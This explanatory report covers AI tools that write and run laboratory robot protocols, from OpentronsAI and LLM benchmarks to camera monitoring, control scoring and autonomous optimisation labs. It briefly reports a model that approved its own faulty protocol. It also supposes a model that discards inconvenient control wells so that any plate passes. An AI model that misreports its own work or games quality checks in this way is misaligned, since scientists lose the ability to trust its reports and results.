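OpentronsAI is a web tool that turns requests like this one into code, and anyone with a free account can use it. According to Opentrons, the user first fills in forms to choose the type of experiment, the pipettes and modules, and the plates and racks, then describes the liquids and steps in text. The forms supply several of the choices missing from the request, but the dead volume, the buffer in the blank and the order of addition may still be unspecified unless the user mentions them or the tool prompts for them.

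The tool then generates a protocol, either in Python or for Protocol Designer, and the user can request changes in a chat. The tool can also edit an existing file, for example to add a Stacker. The user downloads the result and imports it into the Opentrons App.

Atwood, the chief executive, explained the method in an interview for *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* (Demaitre, 2026). OpentronsAI combines language models with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's instructions. The collection contains Opentrons' technical documentation and protocols the company has checked over the years. For the Bradford request, the search might find an earlier protein assay and the commands for the plate reader. The model can then adapt working code instead of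 relying on its training for every command. This probably helps most with common assays, because an unusual one may have no close example to copy.

Opentrons' marketing e-book *From Plain English to Protocol* (2026) promises a "validated, runnable protocol" and a completed experiment on the same day, but the company's documentation warns that OpentronsAI can make mistakes and tells users to review its protocols before a run. The validation described in the e-book checks whether the code suits the robot, the pipettes and the deck, so a protocol could pass and still be a bad experiment. Much of what experienced scientists know comes from watching how liquids and reactions behave at the bench, and Atwood acknowledged in the interview that this was hard to encode in an AI system.

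### What Protocol Visualization and other checks can find

The Opentrons App's Protocol Visualization feature, which Opentrons announced on 16 March 2026, plays a protocol as an animation. The user can step through the run or drag a bar along its timeline. Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* describes a list of steps on the left, the deck in the middle and details on the right, including the tips remaining in a rack and the position of the pipette tip inside a well. Clicking a slot opens a closer view of a plate or module. The feature works without a connection to a robot.

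For the protein assay, the scientist could watch the tip racks empty and see where each duplicate goes. To see the liquid levels change clearly, she would have to label the liquids in her Python code. If the number of samples is an adjustable setting, the animation uses the default value unless she is connected to a robot, according to an Opentrons brochure. With a default of 40 samples, she would have to connect to a robot to preview a run of 24.

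The animation shows the steps up to an error but no details of later steps. In Protocol Designer, errors prevent a run, but warnings often do not. Opentrons' *Warnings and errors* gives an overflowing well as an example of a warning, since the robot can still dispense the liquid. In the protein assay, the checks would work roughly as follows.

| Fault | Response of the software |
|---|---|
| The deck holds too few tips for the planned transfers | An error prevents the run |
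| The gripper has to put the plate on the Heater-Shaker while the latch is closed | An error prevents the run, avoiding a collision |
| A well that holds 200 microlitres receives 210 | Protocol Designer can warn the user, but the robot can still run |
| Someone pours buffer into the dye reservoir | None |
| One tip moves the references in order from strongest to weakest | None |
| The plate reader measures the wells before the dye goes in | None |

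The software can find the errors at the top of the table because they break rules about the equipment. The errors at the bottom involve commands that the robot can carry out, so finding them requires knowing what the liquids are and what the experiment is for.

Setty and colleagues tried to supply some of that knowledge by writing 22 rules for common assays, such as the order of the Bradford references, and giving them to language models along with the protocol code. They tested five models on 24 protocols for the OT-2, 13 of which contained one deliberate error each. All five models found all 13 errors. The models also raised between one and three false alarms with the rules, compared with between three and eight without them. Without the rules, GPT-4o flagged eight of the nine sound protocols. A simpler program that searched the code for suspicious patterns missed five errors.

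The remaining two protocols came from Opentrons' own tutorials. The researchers had counted them as correct, but the models found that both reused tips in a serial dilution that required new ones. That is good evidence that the method finds real mistakes. The 13 deliberate errors are weaker evidence, because each broke one of the rules on the list. A laboratory with an unusual assay would have to write its own rules, and the checker still couldn't detect buffer in the dye reservoir.

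### GPT-4 and an Opentrons robot in 2023

Researchers connected a language model to an Opentrons robot well before the company promoted AI so heavily. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight, Kline and Gomes, 2023) described Coscientist, an early agent built around OpenAI's GPT-4. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools and responds to the results. GPT-4 could search the web, run Python code, search equipment documentation and send commands to laboratory instruments.

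The documentation search mattered because GPT-4 did not have reliable knowledge of the equipment. Software divided the OT-2's programming manual into sections and retrieved those relevant to the task. When GPT-4 used a wrong command for the Heater-Shaker, which was newer than GPT-4's training data, it used the manual to correct the code. OpentronsAI now uses similar retrieval.

Coscientist began with simple tasks such as filling wells to make coloured shapes. The researchers then asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon-containing molecules, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. GPT-4 looked up the chemistry, chose from the available reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the code, but people moved the plates by hand. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

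The experiment showed that a general-purpose model could turn a short request into a real chemical product. But the reactions were standard, with plenty of published instructions, and two successes were too few to show how often the system would fail. Setty and colleagues point out that Coscientist corrected code after something had gone wrong and did not check the assay's logic beforehand.

### Tests of newer models

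In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked five models to plan a PCR experiment, the standard way of copying DNA. One version of the task specified the volumes and plate layout. The other gave the goal and some limits of the equipment, and the model had to work out the rest. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing and extra steps. Working alone, the models scored between 0.80 and 1.00 with the detailed instructions and between 0.55 and 0.67 without them.

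That drop is more informative than the ranking of the models, because GPT-5 had the advantage of having written the reference plan, which a biologist approved. Every model did worse when it had to make the choices itself, as it would with a one-sentence request. The errors included wrong volume calculations and reagents in the wrong wells.

Hsu and colleagues also had six models translate a plan into commands for several machines, including an OT-2 and a robotic arm. GPT-5 got the whole sequence right on the first attempt. The other five produced commands for the arm to put the plate into a closed thermocycler, and later into a closed plate reader. A physics simulation detected these collisions, and the models corrected them after one or two rounds of error messages. Asking a model to review its own work was less effective. In a harder task with two plates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly revised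 its protocol and then approved a version that still put plates into closed machines.

The simulation did not model liquids or biology, so it could not catch every error. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced a protocol that passed every physical check but never removed the plate's seal before the measurement, and a researcher had to spot the mistake. For the final test, the team ran a PCR protocol on the real machines with no one intervening between steps. The reaction copied DNA in the test wells but not in the controls, and the readings were similar to those from a manual run. The result is convincing for one short, standardised experiment.

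The trouble with closed lids seems to be part of a wider weakness. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) compared models' readings of biological protocols with human annotations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 78 percent of the annotated actions, but only 63 percent of the actions it produced were correct. All the models did worse at stating what must be true before and after each action. It is easy to extract "put the plate in the reader" from a text, but harder to work out that the lid must be open, because people who write protocols seldom mention it.

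The test closest to the Bradford request comes from South Korea. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a written protocol into a structured list of steps. Ordinary software then applied fixed rules to turn each step into robot commands. One instruction to wash the plate four times became 34 commands. A second model compared the result with the original text and sent back any errors.

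The researchers tested this on 30 protocols for ELISA, a family of assays that use antibodies to detect proteins. Before any correction, GPT-5 reproduced 99.8 percent of the expected details, GPT-4.1 93 percent and GPT-4.1-nano 7 percent. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model checked the protocols. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the accuracy of all seven models, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved too many faulty protocols to help much. When GPT-5 wrote the robot commands directly, without the fixed rules, it was slower and less accurate. Its mistakes included wrong tip use, wrong coordinates and steps out of order.

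Choi and colleagues then ran a Bradford assay on a robot they had designed. The written request specified 10 microlitres of sample, 200 microlitres of dye, 30 seconds of shaking, a ten-minute wait and a reading at 595 nanometres. A person had already assigned the wells in a plate-layout editor. The robot completed the assay, and the readings of the five protein references rose steadily with concentration, as expected.

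The sample results are less satisfactory because all five fell between 2.2 and 4.5 micrograms per millilitre, below the references' range of 5 to 25. The concentrations therefore depend on extending the reference line below its lowest point, where nobody had checked it. The scientist should have diluted the samples less or used weaker references. The translation was accurate and the robot did as instructed, so neither could have prevented this.

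OpentronsAI did worst in the largest test, which Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*. They built an agent called ProtoPilot and a benchmark of 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology. To pass a task, code had to be valid Python, match the quantities in the written procedure, and pass the robot maker's checks for problems such as impossible volumes or two objects in one slot. The main test used the AlphaTool, a robot from the Chinese company MGI. The table shows some of the 13 systems.

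| System | Tasks that passed every check | Fidelity to the written protocol, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 94.1 |
| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 97.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.0% | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 98.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12.2% | 96.6 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 7.5% | 97.9 |

GPT-5.5 followed the written steps more closely than ProtoPilot did, but most of GPT-5.5's code failed. The general-purpose models seem to have captured the experiments correctly but written code that broke the robot's rules. Unlike them, ProtoPilot had a library of reusable instructions about deck layouts, instruments and their commands. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would do with the same library.

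Jiang and colleagues also tested 34 tasks on the OT-2's software. ProtoPilot passed 30 (88.2 percent), while OpentronsAI, whose maker also makes the OT-2, passed 11 (32.4 percent). The exact gap should be treated with some caution because the sample is small and the same team designed both ProtoPilot and the test. Users can also send failed code back to OpentronsAI for correction. Even so, a pass rate of about one in three is hard to reconcile with the validated protocol promised in the e-book.

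These scores come from checks on code, without a robot moving any liquid. In separate laboratory work, ProtoPilot prompted users for their available reagents and equipment, then generated protocols for an automated workstation. In one run, bacteria grew in all 96 wells where they were placed. In a more demanding project, sequencing confirmed 15 of 16 planned changes to two genes.

A serial dilution gave weaker evidence. The protocol diluted bacteria tenfold twelve times, but the starting reading was only about 0.71 and an empty well read about 0.04, so the expected signal was already close to the background after two dilutions. The measurements therefore confirmed the start of the series but gave almost no information about the last ten steps.

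One test, for the biosecurity research benchmark *ABC-Bench* (2026), did use a Flex. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit and live photographs of the robot's deck. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. The person loaded the script without edits and ran it on the robot once it produced no errors. The photographs showed the model what was on the deck, which a written request usually leaves out.

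Together, these studies suggest that AI could easily turn the Bradford request into a protocol if someone specifies the assay properly and the software has accurate information about the robot. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or early 2026. Newer ones will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but users will still have to supply details missing from the request, such as which buffer is in the tubes.

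### The HighRes partnership

OpentronsAI writes protocols for one robot, but many experiments also need instruments that the Flex cannot reach. Laboratories coordinate these with orchestration software, which schedules several machines and passes samples and data between them. HighRes, a Massachusetts company, sells an orchestration program called Cellario. On 4 February 2026, Opentrons and HighRes announced what they called the industry's first "agent-to-agent" laboratory workflow, in which the two companies' AI systems exchange instructions.

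HighRes and Opentrons planned to demonstrate their combined system at SLAS, a laboratory automation conference held in Boston from 9 to 11 February. *HighRes® and Opentrons® Announce Strategic Partnership* lists three components: HighRes's orchestration software, OpentronsAI and an Opentrons MCP server. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for language models to use outside software. The system was meant to turn a request in ordinary language into a workflow for quantitative PCR, which measures how much of a particular DNA sequence a sample contains.

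The companies did not specify which agent would make which decision, but their products suggest a likely division. OpentronsAI would choose the pipetting steps and write the code for the Flex, while HighRes's software would schedule the instruments and route the plate between them. The scientist would presumably still choose the samples, the DNA sequence and the controls.

The announcement describes a "semi-automated" workflow, so people would still do part of the work. It came out before the conference and contains no results, so it is evidence only of a planned demonstration. Even a stage demonstration would reveal little about how often the two agents misinterpret each other. For example, one agent might count a plate as ready when the pipetting ends, while the other counts it as ready only after someone has sealed it.

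### Sharing protocols and speaking to the robot

The protocol library in Opentrons' October plans has drawn comparisons with GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, record every change and suggest corrections to each other's work. The company already has a simpler version, called the Protocol Library. Its e-book *Protocol Development* describes a collection of hundreds of protocols that the company has verified, along with others that users have contributed.

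People can start from a protocol in Opentrons' existing library instead of an empty file, and OpentronsAI can retrieve examples from it. Setty and colleagues found the tip-reuse mistakes when they used the library and the company's tutorials for their test. With a GitHub-like system, they could have attached a correction to the faulty scripts, and anyone using a copy could have seen it.

Besides the published code, another laboratory needs the exact plates, tips and pipettes, the digital description of any unusual plate, and the software version. It also needs the catalogue numbers and concentrations of the reagents, the buffer in the samples, the dead volumes and the values of any adjustable settings. For the Bradford assay, the author should include the readings from the reference solutions. A laboratory that gets a very different curve would then know that something is wrong before it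 measures any samples.

A shared protocol should leave out offsets, the small position corrections a robot stores when users align the pipette with each plate before a run. Advanced users can write offsets into the code, but a different robot may need different ones, and Opentrons notes that nobody can change a written-in offset from the touchscreen or the app. A laboratory that downloads such a protocol could end up using offsets meant for another robot.

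Even Opentrons' two robots, the OT-2 and the Flex, need different code. Opentrons says OpentronsAI can adapt OT-2 protocols for the Flex, but the user should then test the result as a new protocol. Earlier projects tried to solve this problem with formats meant for many kinds of equipment. Hsu and colleagues cite XDL for chemistry and Autoprotocol for remotely operated laboratories, and argue that protocols in such formats remained tied to particular setups and took specialist skill to adapt.

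AI translation may be a more practical route. Setty and colleagues report that 53 teams used LabscriptAI, which writes code for several makes of robot, to work on 298 variants of a fluorescent protein. This appears to be the same system that passed only 32.4 percent of the OT-2 tasks in Jiang and colleagues' test. A tool that scores poorly on unaided code can evidently still be useful when people correct it.

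The October plans also include controlling the robots by text or voice. Typed requests already work in OpentronsAI, although the user has to download the protocol and start the run separately. Speech would be convenient for someone wearing gloves, but "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so a misheard command could make the robot dispense the wrong volume. A spoken command that changes a protocol should therefore produce a written version for the scientist to confirm.

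### Checks before the first real run

A new protocol should go through these checks in order, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Each check takes more resources than the last, so it makes sense to find mistakes early.

1. **Review.** Someone who knows the assay reads the whole protocol and checks the plate, volumes, order of addition, tip changes, controls and wavelength. A second language model can help, preferably a different one from the author and with written rules for the assay.

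2. **Simulation.** The scientist imports the file into the Opentrons App, corrects every error and warning, and plays the visualisation with the real number of samples. She compares the deck on the screen with the deck in front of her.

3. **Water run.** She loads the actual plates and tips but fills the tubes and reservoir with water, adding food colouring to show where it goes. She stays beside the robot, which can pause for faults such as an empty well or a blocked tip. At 210 microlitres per well, the full plate should gain about 20.1 grams. Water will not show how a thick or foaming sample behaves.

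4. **Controlled pilot.** She runs the real dye with the references, a blank and a few samples of known concentration, and pipettes the same set by hand on another part of the plate. Before starting, she decides how large a difference she will accept, perhaps 10 percent. If the robot's results fall within that limit, she can load the 40 samples.

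## Monitoring a run, reading the results and choosing the next experiment

After the scientist has loaded her 40 samples and started the protein assay, someone still has to notice if the run goes wrong, judge whether to trust the readings and decide what to test next. These jobs need quite different tools, and the Flex is much better equipped for some than for others. Reports about robots that "interpret" experiments often treat all three as a single skill.

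### Faults that stop the Flex

People who pipette by hand can see when a tip misses the liquid or draws up air. Hamilton, a rival maker of liquid-handling robots, says it builds pressure sensors into its pipettes for this reason. The Flex's pressure sensors can pause a run, but someone then has to decide what to do.

Opentrons' *Protocol Run* lists the user's choices when an error occurs. If a well is empty, the user can fill it and try again, fill it and skip to the next step, ignore the problem or cancel the run. If a tip clogs while drawing up liquid, the user can only retry with new tips or cancel. Before version 8.0 of the robot's software, any error cancelled the run, so these options are an improvement for anyone with scarce samples. They help less overnight, when a half-finished plate would sit in the robot until somebody arrived. In the protein assay, an hour's pause during the dye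 step would give some wells an hour longer than others to develop their colour.

The robot also misses some faults. When an eight-channel pipette picks up only one, two or three tips, its tip sensor is off. If the tips fail to attach, the run continues until something else goes wrong.

A protocol can also respond to a measurement without waiting for a person. One Python command checks a well for liquid and returns true or false, so the code can switch to a second reservoir when the first is empty. The code can also use the plate reader's measurements during the run. These lines add 10 microlitres of reagent to every well that is too pale.

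```python
readings = reader.read()[600]            # absorbance of each well at 600 nm
reader.open_lid()
protocol.move_labware(plate, "D2", use_gripper=True)

for well in plate.wells():
    if readings[well.well_name] < 0.50:  # too pale
        pipette.transfer(10, reagent["A1"], well)
```

A Flex sold today can adjust a dose according to colour, but the scientist has to decide in advance that 0.50 is too pale and that 10 microlitres is the right correction. If the wells are pale because someone filled the dye reservoir with buffer, the robot will still add the reagent.

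### Reports of a robot that watches its samples

Some news coverage of the October funding round went much further, describing the Flex as using cameras and machine learning to detect changes in the colour or cloudiness of samples and adjust doses or the order of steps by itself.

Opentrons' documentation describes a simpler camera. According to *Using the Camera*, every Flex has a two-megapixel camera that can stream live video and take still pictures, at intervals set in the protocol or after a crash. It is off by default, and users have been able to control it only since version 8.8 of the software. They can download the pictures after the run. *Camera steps* suggests using the pictures to check on important steps while away from the bench. Both documents describe a person looking at the images, and neither mentions software that analyses them.

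Opentrons seems unlikely to have such a feature without documenting it, because users would need settings to control which doses the software could change and by how much. The coverage probably presented a plan as a finished function. In his March interview with Demaitre, Atwood listed perception, including AI models that interpret both images and text, among the capabilities that autonomous laboratories need to combine.

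The camera itself would be adequate for part of the job. If one picture spans 80 centimetres of the robot's interior, each pixel covers about 0.4 millimetres. A well in a 96-well plate is roughly 7 millimetres wide, or 17 pixels, which is enough to judge its colour, but a one-microlitre droplet hanging from a tip would be only three pixels wide.

Researchers have shown on other machines that software can respond to a camera image. In a test of *IvoryOS*, a web interface for controlling laboratory equipment, a camera measured the colour of a mixture and software adjusted the proportions of red and blue food colouring until the mixture matched a target colour. In *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a smartphone to measure colours and a 3D printer they converted into a copy of the OT-2 for $1,400.

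Their results also show why it is risky to base automatic corrections on colour. Mixtures made from the same recipe at different stages of the experiment differed by about 3.5 units on a standard scale, where people can just notice a difference of one. A robot that reacted to a shift of that size might change a correct dose. Ayeche and colleagues concluded that unstable measurement and preparation limited accuracy more than the software that chose the recipes did. The plate reader avoids much of this trouble because it has its own lamp and a lid that shuts out room light.

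| Function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pausing for an empty well or a clogged tip | On sale |
| Live video and photographs for a person to check | On sale |
| Changing a dose after a plate reading, by rules the scientist has coded | Possible with equipment on sale |
| Changing a mixture after software analyses a camera image | Demonstrated on other research machines |
| Changing doses or steps on a Flex by machine learning from its camera | Reported in the press, absent from Opentrons' camera documentation |

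### Nvidia's simulators and the trouble with liquids

A vision model needs many labelled pictures of missing tips and air bubbles to learn to recognise them. Laboratories have few such pictures, because faults are rare and most are never photographed. Simulation software can produce thousands, each correctly labelled because the software created the fault shown.

Opentrons (2026) said in its February announcement that it was using two Nvidia products, Isaac and Cosmos, to develop training data for laboratory AI. Nvidia (2026) describes Isaac as a set of simulation frameworks and Cosmos as a set of world models. A simulation framework calculates how robots and objects move. A world model is an AI model that predicts or generates video of how a scene will change. Opentrons did not explain how it divides the work between them, but it could plausibly simulate a Flex with a missing tip in Isaac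 and then use Cosmos to produce many realistic versions with different lighting and plates.

Opentrons' work on AI laboratory robots seems to have been at an early stage. The announcement included no trained model or test results, and Atwood described the cycle of AI planning and robotic testing as a future possibility, beginning "We see a future where". At the SLAS conference that month, scientists could sign up for a new programme to contribute data from real experiments. Opentrons described training with digital twins, simulated copies of real machines, as one of several "emerging approaches". It presented its 10,000 robots as a source of real-world data, but a robot with its camera off records no pictures, and pharmaceutical companies may not want to share unpublished experiments.

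Rigid objects such as plates are fairly easy to simulate because they have a known shape and weight and move predictably when the gripper lifts them. Liquids are harder, especially in small amounts. Surface tension affects water more than gravity does at sizes below about 3 millimetres, and the opening of a pipette tip is much smaller than that. Surface tension depends on what is in the liquid, and a trace of detergent can halve it. Whether a droplet clings to the tip also depends on the plastic and on how fast the tip leaves the liquid. To simulate one transfer accurately, the developers would need measurements that most scientists never make for their samples.

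The simulator's images are also a problem. Clear liquid in a clear plastic well is visible mainly through reflections and the way it distorts what is behind it, and both change when someone moves a lamp. If the simulator draws every bubble with the same bright rim, a vision model may learn to detect the rim and miss real bubbles without one.

Developers usually deal with this by varying the uncertain properties across many simulated runs, so that the model does not depend on one guess, and then testing it on real footage. Simulation research on laboratories is fairly new. Lan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built AutoBio, a simulation and set of tests for robots in biology laboratories, because earlier work had concentrated on household tasks. The most useful evidence from Opentrons would be a trial on real robots with deliberate faults, reporting how many faults the model caught and how many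 correct transfers it wrongly flagged.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can catch nearly every fault even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 transfers and 10 of them go wrong. If the monitor detects 95 percent of faults, it raises 9.5 correct alarms on average. If it also flags 2 percent of the 990 successful transfers, it raises another 19.8 false alarms on average, so only about a third of its alarms are real.

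Faults are so rare that if the monitor wrongly flags even a small share of good transfers, it raises more false alarms than real ones. If only one transfer in 1,000 failed, fewer than 5 percent of the alarms would be real. As the robot's pipetting improves, each alarm therefore becomes less likely to be real unless the monitor improves too.

If the monitor checked each of the protein assay's 192 additions with the same 2 percent error rate, it would raise almost four false alarms per plate, and about 98 percent of plates would have at least one. If every alarm paused the run, nobody could leave the robot alone overnight. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, roughly one plate in six would have a false alarm, and in the 1,000-transfer example nine out of ten alarms would be real.

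A second kind of sensor can reduce false alarms. Suppose a pressure check has the same error rates as the camera, and the robot raises an alarm only when both detect a fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 1,000 transfers produce about 9 real alarms and 0.4 false ones, but the robot misses one fault in ten instead of one in twenty. Taking two photographs with the same camera would help much less, because a reflection that looks like a bubble in the first will probably look like one in the second.

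The robot's response to an alarm should depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. Saving a photograph and marking the well for later review does almost no harm, so many false alarms are tolerable. Adding more reagent cannot be undone. If only a third of alarms were real, a robot that automatically topped up every suspect well would spoil two good wells for each one it repaired.

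### Scoring the controls

After the plate reader has measured the plate, the scientist should check that the assay worked before drawing conclusions about the samples. Many plates include positive controls, which should give a strong signal, and negative controls, which should give almost none. Laboratories that test many samples often summarise the difference between the two with a score called Z′ (pronounced "Z prime"), which Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg introduced for drug screening in 1999.

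Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Suppose the positive controls average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the negative controls average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then:

Z′ = 1 − 3(0.05 + 0.04) / (1.00 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.70

The score can be read as the gap between the positive and negative results, as a share of the distance between their averages. Three standard deviations below the positive average is 0.85, and three above the negative average is 0.22. The gap is 0.63, which is 70 percent of the distance between the averages, so Z′ is 0.70. At a Z′ of zero there is no gap. Screening laboratories commonly want at least 0.5. If both standard deviations in this example doubled, the score would drop to 0.40 and the scientist should look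 for the cause of the scatter.

Calculating Z′ does not require AI, since any spreadsheet can do it. The formula uses only the control wells, so a plate can get a good score even if the sample wells are wrong.

### Plates that mislead a reader

Scientists often express each sample's reading as a percentage of the distance between the controls. With the averages above, a sample that reads 0.55 is halfway, so it scores 50 percent. If the positive control has been in the refrigerator too long and reads only 0.70, but the scatter stays the same, Z′ falls to 0.55 and the plate still passes. But the same sample reading of 0.55 now scores 75 percent.

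Judging by the percentages alone, every sample on the plate appears to have improved by half. If the plate tested a new recipe, an AI model given only those percentages might well attribute the improvement to the recipe. The raw readings would reveal the mistake, because they show that the positive control fell from 1.00 last week to 0.70 today. Software that interprets results therefore needs the raw data and the history of the controls as well as the processed scores.

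A single failed well can cause the opposite error. Suppose the plate has eight positive controls and one of them received no reagent, so it reads 0.10 while the others stay near 1.00. The standard deviation rises to about 0.32 and Z′ falls to about −0.4. A program with a strict cut-off would reject the plate, although the 40 samples might be good. A person would notice the odd reading and check whether the pipette had missed that well. A language model could do the same. But a model that was free to discard any inconvenient control could make almost any plate pass, so the laboratory should set the rules for exclusions before the run.

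A well's position on the plate can also affect its reading. Wells at the edge tend to lose more water and change temperature faster than those in the middle, and 36 of the 96 wells are at the edge. In an overnight test of substances that might stop bacteria from growing, for example, untreated bacteria might read 1.00 in the middle of the plate but only 0.85 at the edge. If the software flags readings below 0.90, it could report all 36 substances at the edge as promising even if none of them has any effect.

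The false results would form an obvious rectangle on a map of the plate, but the pattern would not be visible in a table sorted by substance name. Putting all the untreated controls in column 1 would cause a different error, making bacteria in the middle of the plate appear to grow 18 percent better than normal.

One remedy is to fill the outer wells with water, which leaves more than a third of the plate unavailable for the experiment. Another is to place the controls and the copies of each sample at random. People find random layouts tedious and easily lose their place, but a robot can follow them as easily as any other layout. The robot can therefore make the data more trustworthy even if it has no part in interpreting them.

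### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

If the results are sound, the next step is to choose another experiment. Suppose a scientist wants to find the best conditions for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. She is considering ten settings for each of five variables, such as temperature and acidity. That makes 100,000 combinations, which would fill more than a thousand 96-well plates even if she tested each one only once.

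Bayesian optimisation finds a good combination with far fewer experiments. The laboratory first tests a small set of combinations spread across the whole range. Software then fits a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of every untried combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty grows with distance from the tested conditions. A formula called an acquisition function scores the candidates, and the laboratory runs those with the best scores. The software adds the new results to the model, and the cycle repeats. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* describes the same sequence for low-cost pipetting robots.

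One common acquisition function is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with any outcome that fails to beat it counting as zero. If the best result is f, and the model predicts μ with an uncertainty of σ, the formula is:

EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Suppose the best result so far is 10 and the software has to choose between two candidates.

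| | Uncertain candidate | Safe candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 9.5 ± 3 | 10.5 ± 0.5 |
| z | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| Chance of beating 10 | 43% | 84% |
| Average gain if it does | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected improvement | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The software chooses the uncertain candidate, although its predicted result is slightly worse than the current best. It probably won't beat the current best, but it could do so by a wide margin, while the safe candidate is unlikely to exceed 11 or 12. Even a poor result would improve the model's predictions where it had little data. A scientist with enough enzyme for only one more experiment might reasonably prefer the safe candidate if any improvement would be enough.

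Bayesian optimization is most useful when experiments are slow. The review *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robotic system that Kanda and colleagues built to turn stem cells into retinal cells. It tested 143 of 200 million possible conditions, and the best scored 88 percent higher for pigmentation than the best earlier manual cultures. The search still took 111 days because the cells needed time to develop.

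Bayesian optimisation also needs a number to maximise and a list of things to vary, so it cannot propose an ingredient that nobody listed. If measurement noise made the best result read 10 when its true value was 9, the software will compare every candidate with a figure that is too high. Repeating the best experiments, or using a version of the method that allows for noise, reduces this risk.

### A closed loop around a Flex

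*Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* (Putz, Teetz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany that combined these steps. An Opentrons Flex mixed enzyme reactions, a separate robotic arm carried the plates, and a plate reader from another manufacturer measured how fast the colour changed. Python software turned each set of conditions into commands by filling in prepared templates, so no language model wrote the protocols. After each cycle, the software analysed the readings and chose the next conditions.

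The team wanted to choose an optimisation method before using enzyme to run it. They first measured one enzyme's activity while varying acidity, temperature, salt, solvent and hydrogen peroxide. The best conditions gave 790 units of activity per milligram. They then interpolated between the measurements and ran more than 10,000 simulated searches on the resulting map.

Bayesian optimisation did best, followed by a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most successful conditions. The top ten versions of the genetic algorithm averaged 579 units, or 73 percent of the known maximum, while the top ten versions of simulated annealing, the weakest method, averaged 527. The comparison is more convincing than a single lucky search would be, but straight-line interpolation may make the map simpler than the real chemistry, and repeated measurements of the enzyme varied by 13 percent on average.

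The researchers then used the winning method on the robot with several pairs of enzymes and starting chemicals, and reported that the method found good conditions much faster than traditional methods. People still had to restock plates and tips after several cycles and handle chemicals that were not stable on the deck. Setting up the system also required programming. The Opentrons robot and the arm could be controlled directly from Python, but each instrument without a Python interface took two to three extra days of work.

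This is good evidence that a Flex can be part of a closed loop. A customer would need to add the arm, the reader and the software to copy the setup.

### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein

Language models can choose experiments differently from Bayesian optimisation, by drawing on published chemistry, suggesting new ingredients and explaining their reasons. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, tested this on a large scale with GPT-5. The robots belonged to Ginkgo, and none of those described was an Opentrons machine.

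The task was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, scientists break cells open and mix the extract with DNA and chemicals to make a protein without growing living cells. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much of it is in each well. Because every experiment produced a clear number, the problem was well suited to automation.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each meant to hold 78 mixtures in four copies, purified protein at 15 known concentrations, and positive and negative controls. Ordinary software checked that each design was complete and that the robots could carry it out. Ginkgo's system then mixed the liquids, incubated the plates, took the readings and returned the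 results to GPT-5.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without any example recipes or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff supplied some of the ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained web access, analysis tools and a paper with the best existing recipe; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
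| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The method stayed much the same |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide written by experts helped to select the designs |

The published total for the six rounds is 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, although the figures for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. The whole project included about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous best recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025 and which cost $698 per gram. These figures cover the reaction ingredients but not the robots or staff.

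About half of the saving came from a higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. A litre of the new mixture cost roughly $1,280 instead of $1,676 and produced 3.04 grams of protein instead of 2.4. The mixture was cheaper mostly because it used less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The robots normally added fixed amounts of both to every well, so this part of the saving probably came more from the researchers' set-up than from GPT-5. GPT-5's contribution was to find mixtures that made more protein despite containing less of these two ingredients.

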